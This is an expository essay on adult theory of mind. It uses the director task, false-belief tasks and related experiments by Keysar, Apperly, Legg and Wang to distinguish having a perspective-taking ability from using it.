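# Having a capability versus using it: adult theory of mind and what tests show about AI systems

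## What it means to have an ability and not use it

A person can have a mental ability and still fail to use it when the situation calls for it. The standard example is a simple game that psychologists call the director task. Two players, a director and a listener, sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments are open on both sides, and others have a back panel that hides their contents from the director. The listener sees three presents, the largest of which is behind a panel. When the director asks him to move "the large present", she can only mean the larger of the two she can see. The listener knows which compartments are closed to her because the experimenter has just shown him, but he quite often reaches for the largest present anyway. Psychologists call this an egocentric error, because the object fits the words from the listener's side of the shelves but cannot be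 the one the director meant. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020) used the presents in a version played on a computer screen, in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*

The listener fails to use his theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, know, believe or want, and to explain or predict what they do from it. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have one. The word "theory" can mislead. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, left open whether ordinary people hold anything like a scientific theory of the mind. They used the word because everyday explanations of behaviour refer to mental states and connect them coherently, with desires and beliefs leading to acts, and the success or failure of the acts leading to feelings. Some researchers prefer "mindreading",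 which, according to the 2025 article *At the heart of human communication*, typically refers to how people apply what they know about mental states.

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argued that children have something close to the adult ability by age 6, and that even adults do not reliably use it to interpret what other people do. This kind of argument needs separate evidence that people have the ability, which usually comes from a test for young children.

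### The false-belief task

Correctly predicting what someone will do does not show that the predictor has thought about that person's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this point in reply to Premack and Woodruff, and *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates it with an example. If there is chocolate in a basket and someone is searching for food, an observer can expect her to look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without considering what she believes. A prediction based on her beliefs differs from one based on the facts only when she believes something false.

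Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a task for children in 1983. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting his chocolate, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will go. The right answer is the blue cupboard. To check that the child has followed the story, the experimenter then asks where Maxi put the chocolate at the beginning and where it is now. A well-known variant replaces Maxi and his mother with two characters called Sally and Anne.

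Wellman and colleagues pooled the results of 178 studies. In nearly all of them the child chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. At two and a half, children were wrong more than 80% of the time, usually naming the place where the chocolate really was. Children scored below chance until about 3 years and 5 months, reached 50% at 3 years and 8 months, and did reliably better than chance from the age of 4. By 4 years and 8 months, about three answers in four were right. It made no significant difference whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he thought or what he would say.

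Bloom and German think a pass is informative and a failure much less so. To pass, a child must follow two characters, remember the old and new places, and understand that the question is where Maxi *will* look, not where he should. They read the evidence as showing that easier versions lower the passing age by six months to a year. Wellman and colleagues found that such changes helped children of all ages about equally. For instance, presenting the move as a deliberate trick nearly doubled the odds of a right answer, but children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right over the same years. They concluded that children's understanding of belief itself changes. This dispute is about three-year-olds. Healthy adults have little trouble with the task, and the listener who takes the hidden present would almost certainly pass it.

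### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the usual terms for this kind of gap, competence and performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as the constrained way that knowledge shows up in speech. People who know their grammar still run out of memory halfway through a long sentence, get distracted, or make slips of the tongue, so a linguist who took every slip for a gap in the speaker's knowledge would write down the wrong grammar.

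Psychologists apply the distinction to abilities of all sorts. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour comes to that standard. The two can part in either direction. A student who knows the subject may fail the exam from nerves, and one who does not may pass by cheating. (How far any of this carries over to machines is a matter of dispute.)

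Nerves are only one possible obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf mention the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by removing a mark from its body. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because the mark does not bother it. They also mention a student who cannot solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper.

The listener in the director task fits this scheme only loosely. The nervous student tries to recall what she knows and cannot, but the listener faces no such obvious obstacle. The panels are in plain view, and if somebody asked him whether the director could see the largest present, he would very likely say no. The term "performance failure" covers both people, and also a listener who thought hard about the director's view and got it wrong.

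### Four explanations of a result

One explanation of a wrong answer is that the person lacks the ability. A child with no idea that people can believe untrue things will not work out where Maxi goes. But to show that an ability is missing, a tester has to rule out difficulty with the task's other demands, which takes more than one test. Bloom and German compare three-year-olds with older autistic children, since both groups tend to fail the false-belief task. The three-year-olds also fail when the question is about an out-of-date photograph instead of a belief, so their trouble may not be specific to beliefs. The autistic children pass the photograph test, so Bloom and German think their difficulty does concern beliefs. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, cite a competing argument that autistic people do poorly on many such tests because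 the tests ask them to take the perspective of people unlike themselves.

The person may instead have the ability and not use it. The listener hears "the large present" and takes a good match without considering what the director can see. Wang and colleagues give the example of Prue Leith, a judge on *The Great British Bake Off*, who in 2017 congratulated the winner on Twitter hours before the final aired. She had forgotten that she was in a time zone ahead of the UK. Nobody would conclude that she lacks the ability to understand that viewers may not know something she knows.

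But she may instead have thought about the viewers and got the hour wrong, which would explain her mistake just as well. She would then have used the ability badly, meaning that it affected what she did, but she started from a wrong premise or made a mistake along the way. In the game, a listener who considers the director's view can still misjudge which compartments have panels, and so pick up the same wrong present as a listener who never considered it. Counting errors won't distinguish these two listeners, but measuring how long each hesitated or where each looked first might.

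A right answer may not show the ability either, because a person can reach it another way. The psychologist William Fabricius and his colleagues argue that four- and five-year-olds pass the false-belief task with a rule of thumb that doesn't involve beliefs: people who have not seen what happened do not know, and people who do not know get things wrong. By this rule, Maxi will look in the wrong place because he did not see the move, and the blue cupboard is the only wrong place available. Monograph Matters' *Perceptual Access Reasoning* (2021) noted that Fabricius attributes young children's success to the task, whereas researchers more often attribute their failure to it.

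The rule should give the wrong answer in one situation. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, then leaves and returns. He knows where the chocolate is but cannot see it when he returns, so a child who relies on the rule will predict that he goes to the original cupboard. Children between 4 and about 8 to 10 tend to make this mistake, while three-year-olds do not.

Schidelko and Rakoczy instead favour the explanation that four-year-olds understand belief but find the question so trivial that they suspect a trick. They tested 165 children aged 4 to 7. In the most telling condition, one character in a story had a true belief and another had a false belief, so it made sense to ask about each. The rule of thumb cannot produce the right answer for both, but the children mostly got both right. Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children accounted for this success. The seven-and-a-half-year-olds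 averaged 0.90, while the four-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.55, which is no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko answered in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) that his figures include children who had failed a preliminary false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, every age group gave at least 75% correct answers.

That reply is persuasive, since the puzzle only concerned children who pass the false-belief task. However, the analysis of this condition was exploratory, and Rakoczy and Schidelko leave room for a compromise in which young children have the concept of belief but sometimes fall back on the rule of thumb. If so, the four-year-old who gets the question about Maxi wrong has the concept but isn't using it, much like the adult who takes the wrong present.

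Millière and Rathkopf use addition to distinguish an unusual method from a shortcut. A general method for adding counts as competence even if it differs from the one most people use, but a table of memorised sums does not, because it is useless for any sum outside the table.

### Spontaneous and prompted use

In the false-belief task, the question "Where will he look?" directs the child's attention to what Maxi might be thinking. A pass is therefore evidence of prompted use, which is use after a question, instruction or example has called for the ability. Spontaneous use happens without such a cue. Most everyday use has to be spontaneous, since listeners in a conversation aren't normally asked what the speaker can see.

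Two-year-olds appear to take account of what another person knows without being asked to, although they cannot yet pass the false-belief task. Bloom and German describe a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which children of this age watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent.

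Three-year-olds can give one answer in words and another with their eyes. Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, discuss an experiment in which someone moves a character's cheese while he sleeps. The children said he would look for it where it really was, but when the experimenter wondered aloud where he was going to look, they glanced at the place where he believed it was. It is uncertain what such glances reveal. Infants also seem to expect people to act on false beliefs, but sceptics attribute this to a simpler rule, that people look for things where they last saw them.

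Adults, by contrast, find direct questions about beliefs easy. Wang and colleagues concluded that listeners do not readily work out what the speaker's view implies for the meaning of her words, but can do so when prompted. A worked example at the start made egocentric errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. Listeners who got no example had still been told, in general terms, to keep the director's perspective in mind, so prompts vary in strength, and a weak one may achieve little.

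What a test shows about a person's mind depends heavily on how much the test brings to their attention. People may answer a direct question correctly using an understanding that seldom guides what they do, while a test without such a question can miss an understanding that a single question would have brought out. Someone who has an ability but doesn't use it may only need a reminder, whereas someone who lacks it needs to learn it.

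## Communication games in which adults overlook what their partner can see

Adults did very well in the communication games that came before the director task. The psychologists Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg described one in 1977 in which two players sat on opposite sides of a screen. The director had a chart showing a series of drawings and had to describe them well enough for his partner, who could not see the chart, to arrange the drawings in the same way. According to *The director task* (Rubio Fernandez, 2017), Krauss and Glucksberg reported that adults found this "trivially easy" and made virtually no errors.

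This seems to be better evidence that directors use their theory of mind than that listeners do. A good director has to think about how his partner will interpret a description. But the listener could also see the drawings being described, so a listener who never thought about the director, and picked whichever drawing best fitted the words, would have made the same moves. The false-belief task was designed to avoid a similar problem.

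### Testing for the use of common ground

Common ground is what two people both know or see and know that they share. The last condition makes it narrower than shared information. If Susan has reviewed a colleague's paper and he has found out, they both know that she reviewed it. This becomes common ground only when she also knows that he knows, he knows that she knows this, and so on.

In 1981, Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson proposed that listeners work out what a speaker means by searching only the common ground. On this view, a listener would not consider an object that he knew the speaker could not see. Clark and Carlson thought that listeners would do best by limiting their search in this way, but that only evidence could settle whether they do. In *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*, Barr traces the later experiments to this proposal.

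*Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) argued that much of the evidence psychologists had collected could not settle whether listeners rely on common ground, the information they know they share with a speaker. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, describes asking a florist "How much is that flower?" while waving at a whole display. She immediately told him the price of a striking Bird of Paradise. She may have reasoned that the flower stood out to both of them, but she would have given the same answer if she had considered only what stood out to her. Anything in the common ground is by definition available to each person separately, so a listener may use it without considering whether it is shared.

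Keysar imagines a struggling assistant professor who dreams that a Saint of Publications will bless any good paper on request. He writes a good paper, asks for the blessing, and a journal accepts it. After many acceptances he believes in the saint, although the journals may have accepted the papers because they were good. To find out, he would have to submit some good papers without the blessing. Similarly, to test whether people rely on common ground in conversation, researchers have to keep a piece of information the same and change only whether it is common ground.

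Keysar accepted that people know a good deal about what others know. He cited evidence that readers keep close track of who knows what in a story, and that people accurately estimate what members of different communities know. But he argued that people might have this knowledge and still not use it when they speak or listen, so an experimenter has to show separately that they use it.

### The small candle

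Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, built a game in which listeners would reach one answer from their own view and another from the view they shared with their partner. In the first experiment, 20 native English speakers each sat facing a grid of 16 slots, with the director on the other side. Panels hid the contents of two to four slots from the director. The director had a photograph of the grid with the objects rearranged, and told the listener what to move until the grid matched it. The director was an undergraduate assistant following a script, but the listeners thought the roles had been assigned at random.

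The experimenters took steps to make sure listeners understood what the director could see. His photograph showed the same slots blocked, which made it clear that only objects both players could see were part of the game. The players also swapped roles for one practice trial, which put the listener on the director's side of the grid. The director was a confederate, and to help him pass as a real player, the experimenters gave him photographs that showed a mirror image of his view, and he occasionally confused left and right. No listener became suspicious during the experiment. When the experimenters afterwards offered money for a correct guess about whether the partner had been a confederate, two listeners guessed that he had. The pattern of results was the same without them.

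One grid contained three candles, and a panel hid the smallest from the director. When he asked the listener to move "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see, but from the listener's side the hidden candle fitted the description better. Another grid had three blocks, with the lowest hidden from the director. When he asked for "the bottom block", he meant the one in the second row from the bottom, but the listener could also see the one in the bottom row.

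For each of these critical trials, there was a matching control trial in which the experimenters replaced the hidden object with something that did not fit the director's words, such as a toy monkey in place of the smallest candle. Each listener did six trials of each kind. People look around a grid whatever they have just heard, so without the control trials, a glance at the hidden candle would be weak evidence that the listener had considered it.

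An eye-tracker recorded where the listeners looked. People's eyes usually land on an object just before they reach for it, so the order and timing of their looks give some idea of which objects they are considering. The experimenters counted looks of at least a tenth of a second, from when the director named the object through the listener's last look at the shared object before reaching for it.

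Listeners reached for the hidden object on 23% of critical trials. On 6% they corrected themselves, and on the other 17% they picked it up and moved it. Nobody reached for the hidden object on a control trial.

The hidden object also slowed the listeners down. Counting from the director's words, they took an average of 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the shared object than in control trials. Some very slow trials inflate that average, but the median delay was still 0.7 seconds. On average, listeners first looked at the hidden object about 0.6 seconds before they first looked at the shared one. They then took another 2.1 seconds to settle on the shared object, compared with 1.1 seconds in control trials, so they had often seen the right candle and were still not sure that it was the right one.

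A listener who relied entirely on his own view would have moved the hidden candle every time. These listeners usually left it alone, so their knowledge of the director's view must have had some influence. Keysar and his colleagues think listeners first took "the small candle" to mean the smallest one they could see, then corrected themselves when they remembered that the director could not see it. Sometimes they corrected themselves too late or not at all.

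### Listeners who hid the objects themselves

A simpler possible explanation for the errors was that the blocked slots changed from one grid to the next and listeners lost track of them. Such mistakes would tell us little about whether adults use their theory of mind.

Keysar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 40 new listeners. The blocked slots were in the same places in every grid, and the listeners helped put the objects in them. These changes made little difference. Listeners reached for the hidden object on 5% of critical trials and grabbed it on another 15%, even though they had helped hide it from the director shortly before. On control trials, they reached only once.

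| | Experiment 1, critical | Experiment 1, control | Experiment 2, critical | Experiment 2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Average time spent looking at it | 420 ms | 178 ms | 452 ms | 106 ms |
| Median time to settle on the shared object | 2,767 ms | 2,067 ms | 3,300 ms | 2,600 ms |
| Trials with a reach for the hidden object, completed or not | 23% | none | 20% | one reach |

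A listener might also suspect that somebody had put the third candle behind a panel for a reason. The experimenters told some listeners that a random process had selected the hidden objects, and others that the experimenter had selected them. The two groups behaved alike.

In the second experiment, during the five seconds before the critical instruction, listeners looked at shared objects more often than at hidden ones (an average of 0.18 looks versus 0.05) and for longer (86 milliseconds versus 17). They seemed to be preparing to choose from the objects that both players could see, but after the director spoke, they searched the hidden objects as well.

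These figures are small because listeners made few looks of either kind in those seconds. The preference could also have arisen simply because nothing behind a panel had needed moving so far. Either way, listeners were treating the two kinds of object differently just before they heard the instruction, so it is hard to argue that they had forgotten which was which.

### The tape in the bag

In the candle game, the listener can see the object that is hidden from the director. He hears "small candle" while looking at a very small candle, so he may make the error because the wrong candle is visible to him. Keysar's 2003 experiments with Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr ruled out this explanation by putting the object out of the listener's sight too. Before the instructions began, the listener hid an object in a bag, so he knew what it was but the director did not. In one case, the bag contained a roll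 of tape, and both players could see a cassette tape. When the director asked the listener to move "the tape", she could only have meant the cassette.

Listeners tried to move the bag in 30% of cases. The roll of tape was now hidden from the listener as well as the director, so a listener who reached for the bag was relying on his memory of putting the tape inside. He should also have remembered that the director did not know about it.

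Most listeners (71%) tried to move the bag at least once, and 46% did so at least twice. Nobody tried to move it in the control condition, where its contents did not fit the director's words, which rules out the possibility that listeners just liked moving the bag or had misunderstood the rules. But more than a quarter of the listeners never made the error, and those who did usually did not make it every time.

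In a second experiment, listeners believed that the director thought a different object was in the bag, rather than just not knowing what was there. A listener who thinks she merely doesn't know might suppose that she has guessed, but if she is convinced that the bag contains something else, she has no reason to call its contents "the tape". Listeners still took the hidden object to be the one she meant.

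The situation resembles the false-belief task, since the listener knows that the director has a false belief and has to interpret her words accordingly. The main difference is that nobody asks him what she thinks.

Keysar, Lin and Barr drew a fairly precise conclusion from this. Adults can tell their own beliefs apart from other people's when they reflect on them, but they do not routinely use this ability to interpret what other people do. They proposed that important parts of the adult theory of mind are not fully built into the system with which people understand language. The claim is about reliability. In 70% of cases listeners did not try to move the bag, and the paper does not argue that adults never take account of what a speaker knows. (An online student replication in 2023 also found the effect, although its procedure differed from the original in several ways.)

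### Speakers who forget what their listeners know

Speakers, too, know things that their listeners do not, and have to choose their words with that in mind. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, examined when speakers do this. They might consider the listener from the moment they begin to plan a sentence, or they might plan it from their own point of view and then check the plan for anything the listener would not understand.

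The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Pragmatics > Common Ground* uses two triangles to explain Horton and Keysar's design. The speaker has to describe the larger triangle to a listener. If both of them can see the smaller one, it makes sense to say "the large triangle". If only the speaker can see it, "large" depends on a comparison the listener cannot make. Horton and Keysar compared how often speakers used such words in the two situations. This is the kind of test Keysar called for a year later, because the speaker sees the same triangles both times and only the listener's access to one of them changes.

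When speakers could take their time, they adapted to the listener, using such words more often if the listener could see the object of comparison. Under time pressure this difference disappeared. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan what to say without considering the listener, then screen the plan for things that are not common ground. A speaker in a hurry has less opportunity to do this screening.

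This fits well with the delays in the candle game, where listeners also seemed to start from their own view and then correct it. But a listener who hears "the large triangle" and sees only one triangle will probably find it without trouble, so a hurried speaker has little reason to leave out "large". Speakers may well take more care when the wrong word would send the listener to the wrong object.

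Keysar and Anne Henly studied speakers whose listeners often did misunderstand them. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers said ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey a particular meaning. In "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", for example, either person could be riding. A picture showed the speaker which meaning to convey, and the speaker could use only tone of voice and emphasis to do so. The listener then decided what the speaker meant, and the speaker estimated whether the listener had understood.

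The essay *Illusion of Transparency* reports that speakers thought the listener had understood them 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%. Their errors were mostly overestimates. Speakers thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but thought they had been misunderstood in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood.

Keysar and Henly tested whether knowing the intended meaning of a sentence is enough to make it seem clear. They told other people the meaning and had them overhear the speakers. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers had conveyed it, so something about being the speaker must have contributed to the error.

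Keysar called this an illusion of control in an interview with the University of Chicago Chronicle. He compared it to the lottery, where people who pick their own numbers feel they have a better chance than people who get random ones. Speakers feel that their intonation makes their meaning clear, and they still felt this after a warning. They overestimated themselves more with structurally ambiguous sentences, like the one about the bicycle, than with those containing an ambiguous word. Henly's explanation was that speakers realise intonation cannot show which sense of a word they mean.

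These speakers used their theory of mind but misjudged what the listener had understood, and their errors ran in a predictable direction. The experimenters asked them directly whether the listener had understood, so they could hardly avoid thinking about the listener's mind. Unlike the listener who reaches for the bag, they resemble somebody who remembers the time difference but miscalculates it. A reminder to consider the other person would probably have helped them little, since they were already doing so.

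### How much the errors can establish

The strongest evidence is what listeners did with their hands. A listener who picks up an object that he has just hidden from the director has relied on his own view, at least on that occasion. The looks are harder to interpret, because people who hear the word "candle" may glance at any candle in front of them, whether or not they think the speaker could mean it. Comparing the candle with the toy monkey does not rule this out, because the monkey is both the wrong object and has the wrong name. Some of the extra looks may therefore show only that listeners recognised a word.

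The experiments also could not show when listeners start to use their knowledge of the director's view, as Keysar and colleagues acknowledged. Listeners may ignore that view completely until they need to correct a mistake. Or they may take it into account a little from the beginning, so that hidden objects are less likely to come to mind but still do so fairly often.

The reason follows from Keysar's own 1997 rule. The control trials changed the object behind the panel from a candle to a monkey, but left the panel in place. To test whether the panel had any early effect, the experimenters would have needed to show listeners the same small candle in an open slot and in a blocked one. Less looking at the candle in the blocked slot would mean that the director's view had some effect at first, while equally quick and frequent looks in both slots would mean that it had none. This difference matters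 a good deal to the question of having an ability versus using it. A listener whose knowledge of the director's view always has some influence, but not enough to prevent every error, is using the ability partially, while one who consults that knowledge only after going wrong isn't using it until then. Either listener could easily reach for the wrong candle on 23% of trials.

A figure of around 20% or 30% also doesn't measure how often adults misunderstand each other in ordinary life. The experimenters wrote the instructions and arranged the objects so that the hidden object would fit the words better than the shared one, a design critics have since objected to. In ordinary conversation, speakers often adapt what they say to their listener, as the speakers in Horton and Keysar's study did when they had time. Listeners who rely on their own view will then usually choose the right object, and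 the speaker can correct them when they don't. Keysar and his colleagues made the same point in 2000, and suggested that relying on one's own view may be a sensible way to save effort.

A correct choice in the game is also ambiguous, because the listener may have thought about what the director could see, or he may have noticed that objects behind panels never need moving and stopped paying attention to them. The second method involves no thought about anybody's mind, and Rubio Fernandez discusses claims that people get through the director task using only such general abilities. Bloom and German thought passing the false-belief task was more informative than failing it. In the director task it is nearly the other way round, because an adult who takes the hidden object has shown that what he knew about the director did not guide his choice.

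## Experiments that look for the step at which use fails

A listener who reaches for the smallest candle has seen the panel behind it and knows that the director cannot see through panels. Counting such errors does not show what went wrong between knowing this and reaching for the candle. The psychologist Ian Apperly divided the process into three steps in his 2010 book *Mindreaders*. A listener has to work out the director's perspective, hold it in mind, and use it to interpret what she says.

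In the candle game, the listener works out the speaker's perspective when he notices that a panel blocks her view of the smallest candle. He holds it in mind if he still remembers this when she speaks. He uses it when he concludes that "the small candle" must be a different one, and moves that one. Wang and colleagues divided this last step further, because the listener has to set aside his own view and also infer from hers what she means. He could know that she cannot see one of the candles and still not know which one she means. A failure at this last step would be the clearest case of having the ability without using it.

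People can make errors when a task makes it hard to hold another person's perspective in mind. In *The effects of memory demands on children's perspective-taking abilities*, Zhao, Wang and Apperly (2017) found that 8- and 10-year-olds made more egocentric errors when they had to remember which objects the director could see. Adults playing the usual game have much less to remember because the panels stay in view, so the adults can work out the director's perspective again whenever they need it.

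### Following a director and following a rule

In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (2010), Apperly and his colleagues describe three experiments on the source of adults' errors. One possible source is difficulty switching between perspectives. Researchers can test this by adding a second director who stands on the listener's side of the shelves and sees everything the listener sees. The listener then has to switch perspective whenever the speaker changes, which should produce extra errors if switching is difficult. In the first two experiments, switching had no effect on how often adults failed to use their theory of mind.

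The third experiment compared two groups who looked at the same shelves and had the same right answers. One group had to take account of what the director could see. The other followed an arbitrary rule to ignore any object in a slot with a barrier. The rule excluded exactly the objects that the director could not see, but people could follow it without thinking about her. The group that had to consider the director made more errors.

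This result rules out several simple explanations, because both groups had to understand the instruction, search the shelves, remember what they had been told to do, and leave alone the object that best fitted the words. If adults made egocentric errors only because they could not resist the best match, the two groups should have done equally badly. Apperly and his colleagues concluded that adults switch perspectives efficiently but are relatively inefficient at using what another person knows to interpret what that person says.

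However, the comparison doesn't show whether the extra errors come from working out the director's perspective or from using it. The rule tells people which slots to skip, so they don't have to consider what the director can see or what she could therefore mean.

### A harder perspective to work out

Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, reasoned that if people go wrong while working out the director's perspective, they should make more errors when it is harder to work out. Psychologists distinguish between judging what someone can see (level 1 perspective-taking) and judging how it looks to them (level 2), which children master later. A small child may know that her mother, sitting across the table, can see a picture in the book between them, but not realise that it looks upside down to her mother.

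Legg and colleagues recruited 90 adults online and gave each one of three versions of the task. In the first, opaque barriers hid some objects from the director. In the second, transparent red barriers made yellow objects look orange to her and blue objects look purple. If she asked for "the smallest blue ball", she could not mean a blue ball behind a red barrier, because it looked purple to her. The third had red barriers but no director, and people followed a rule instead.

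Half of the critical trials were ambiguous. The director might ask for "the yellow ball" when there were two identical yellow balls, one behind a barrier. In the other half, which Legg and colleagues called relational, the object behind the barrier fit the request better than the correct object did. A person who ignored the barriers would be wrong about half the time on ambiguous trials and every time on relational ones.

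| Egocentric errors | What the director can see (30 people) | How things look to her (25 people) | Rule, no director (24 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All critical trials | 15.8% | 10.0% | 3.1% |
| Ambiguous trials | 10.4% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Relational trials | 21.3% | 16.5% | 4.7% |

People made slightly fewer errors with the harder perspective, although the difference was not statistically significant on either kind of trial. On relational trials, people made reliably more errors in both versions with a director than they did with the rule. Apperly and his colleagues had also found their difference on relational trials only. This makes sense, because on an ambiguous trial the listener never has to give up the object that seems to him the best match.

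The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two directors, because the groups were small and people varied widely. Legg and colleagues also excluded anyone who could not show at the end that they understood what the barriers did. This removed four people from the group with the red barriers and nobody from the group with the opaque ones, and those four may have been the most likely to get the director's perspective wrong. Red barriers may also be easier to notice. Still, the raw figures show none of the increase that the hypothesis predicted. In Keysar's earlier experiment with the bag, people likewise did no worse when the director had a false belief about the contents than when she did not know them.

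Legg and colleagues think people usually work out the perspective correctly, but that the effort makes them more likely to make errors in the rest of the task. They cite a 2015 study in which a demanding second task increased errors whether people were considering a director or following a rule. If any extra mental work causes errors, working out a perspective might too. This explanation fits their own results a little awkwardly, because a harder perspective should presumably take more effort and so cause more errors. They allow that the two perspectives may have differed in difficulty less than they expected. They also considered a less likely explanation, that a perspective is harder than a rule to keep in mind and apply.

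### An experiment in which another person's perspective helped

Apperly's comparison suggests that people are more egocentric when they think about another person than when they follow an equivalent rule. Three members of Legg's team later found the opposite in a different task. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, had people watch a coloured disc on a screen that lay flat in front of them. The disc moved from the uncovered half of the screen to the half under a blue filter, which made yellow look green, and then back. People clicked on a strip of 24 colours to show how the disc had looked through the filter. An answer was egocentric if it leaned towards the disc's true colour, which the person knew but was supposed to ignore.

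In the first experiment, 38 people saw the disc under the filter themselves. Half reported how it looked to them, and half reported how it looked to the experimenter sitting opposite. The two groups gave almost the same answers, perhaps because everyone could report the colour they had just seen.

Samuel and colleagues therefore hid the filtered disc in half of a second experiment, so that people had to work out its colour. When the disc was hidden, the 22 people who did the experiment alone gave answers an average of 16 pixels closer to the true colour, or about one step on the strip of colours. Another 23 people, who had to say what colour a second volunteer was seeing from the other side, showed no such shift. Samuel and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction in advance.

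They did not think their result contradicted the director task. They used a live person instead of a picture, showed one object at a time instead of a whole set of shelves, and gave no spoken instructions to interpret. The right answer was also the same from both sides of the table. The second volunteer was present only when people had to take her perspective, so her presence alone might have made the difference. The colour filter is probably not the explanation, because Legg's red barriers worked in much the same way and participants in that study made more errors with a director.

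The two findings are compatible if taking another person's perspective helps with one step and the difficulty lies in another. In the filter task, people only had to work out how the disc looked to the other person. In the director task, working out what the other person sees is easy, but people then have to use that to decide what the person's words refer to. People may also have more practice at imagining what others see than at predicting what filters do, as Samuel and colleagues suggested. Nobody has tested this account by changing one difference between the tasks at a time.

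People may also not follow the instructions. In *It's Not You, It's Me*, a review of research on visual perspective-taking, Samuel, Cole and Eacott (2022) noted that removing the director improved performance in some studies and worsened it in others. They suggested that some people given a rule imagine a person behind the shelves anyway, while some given a director just track which objects are behind barriers. Each group's average would then depend on how many people in it used the other group's approach. This weakens the comparison between rules and directors, although it does not explain why Apperly and Legg both found more errors with a director.

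### One worked example

If working out what the director can see is easy, listeners may instead have difficulty using that knowledge to infer what she means. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only what they told people before the game began. Their first experiment had 68 participants aged 18 to 23.

All participants learned that the director stood behind the shelves and knew nothing about the objects in certain slots, so "she cannot possibly ask you to move any of them". The experimenter pointed to these slots. Participants then heard an example in which the director asks for "the short torch" and the shortest torch is in one of those slots.

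Half of the participants heard only that "you would have to consider her perspective when you follow her instructions". For the other half, the experimenter explained the whole chain of reasoning. She pointed to the shortest torch and said that they might be tempted to move it, but that the director couldn't be talking about it because it was not available to her. The experimenter then pointed to the middle torch and said that the director "must be talking about this object", because the director could see it. Finally, both groups looked at a picture of the shelves from the director's side and were asked to keep her perspective in mind.

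The game had 16 critical trials and 16 matched control trials. People had five seconds to look at the shelves before the director spoke. They knew that only their first mouse click counted.

People chose the hidden object on 55.84% of critical trials without the worked example and on 5.48% with it. In the control trials, they clicked on the object that had replaced the hidden one only twice across this experiment and the next.

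The group with the high error rate therefore had the facts and a general reminder, but no demonstration of how the facts changed the meaning of an instruction.

### Misunderstood instructions

A sceptic might say that Wang and colleagues had shown only that clear instructions work better than vague ones. On this view, many people in the first group did not realise that they were supposed to choose from the director's point of view, and the example made this clear. Their errors would then not be evidence about how adults use theory of mind.

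Wang and colleagues answered this by looking at what people did after their first correct answer. Someone who chooses the middle torch over the shortest one has apparently understood what the game requires, so if misunderstanding were the only problem, that person should make almost no more errors. But people without the example still erred on 50.58% of the remaining critical trials. People with the example erred on 9.03%, which was also reliably above zero. These people had evidently understood the task and could do it, but they did not do it every time.

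(The figure of 9.03% is oddly high beside the same group's overall rate of 5.48%. Errors before the first correct answer count towards the overall rate only, so the two averages probably cover different people or trials.)

The argument is strong against the idea that people had no notion of what to do, but weaker against the idea that they had a vague one. A person who was unsure whose point of view counted might choose the middle torch once and then change his mind, so he too would make errors after his first correct answer. Wang and colleagues accepted that the new instructions might have made the task easier to understand, but said that this may not be the full explanation. On average, the first correct answer came on trial 1.44 with the example and on trial 4.58 without it, a large difference that suggests understanding played a part.

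They also pointed to earlier research in which, under the usual instructions, people who scored high on either autistic or psychotic traits were less likely to consider the director's perspective than people with an even balance of the two. This link to social traits would be surprising if errors came only from unclear wording. But the evidence is mixed. Legg and colleagues cite a study in which people with many autistic traits made about as many errors as people with few.

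### A warning compared with a demonstration

The worked example contained both a warning to people not to rely on their own point of view and a demonstration of how the director's point of view settled what she meant. Wang and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment with 100 participants. One version of the instructions included both parts, one only the demonstration with the middle torch, one only the warning about the shortest torch, and one neither.

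| What the example contained | Egocentric errors | Trial of first correct answer (average) | Errors after first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and warning | 9.05% | 1.48 | 15.28% |
| Demonstration only | 13.03% | 2.32 | 14.96% |
| Warning only | 21.04% | 3.16 | 28.97% |
| Neither | 37.67% | 4.12 | 35.71% |

The demonstration significantly reduced errors and the warning did not. This is surprising, because the warning contained all the information a listener needed. It ruled out the shortest torch as the one the director meant, so "the short torch" could only mean the next shortest. Many people apparently did not make this inference by themselves.

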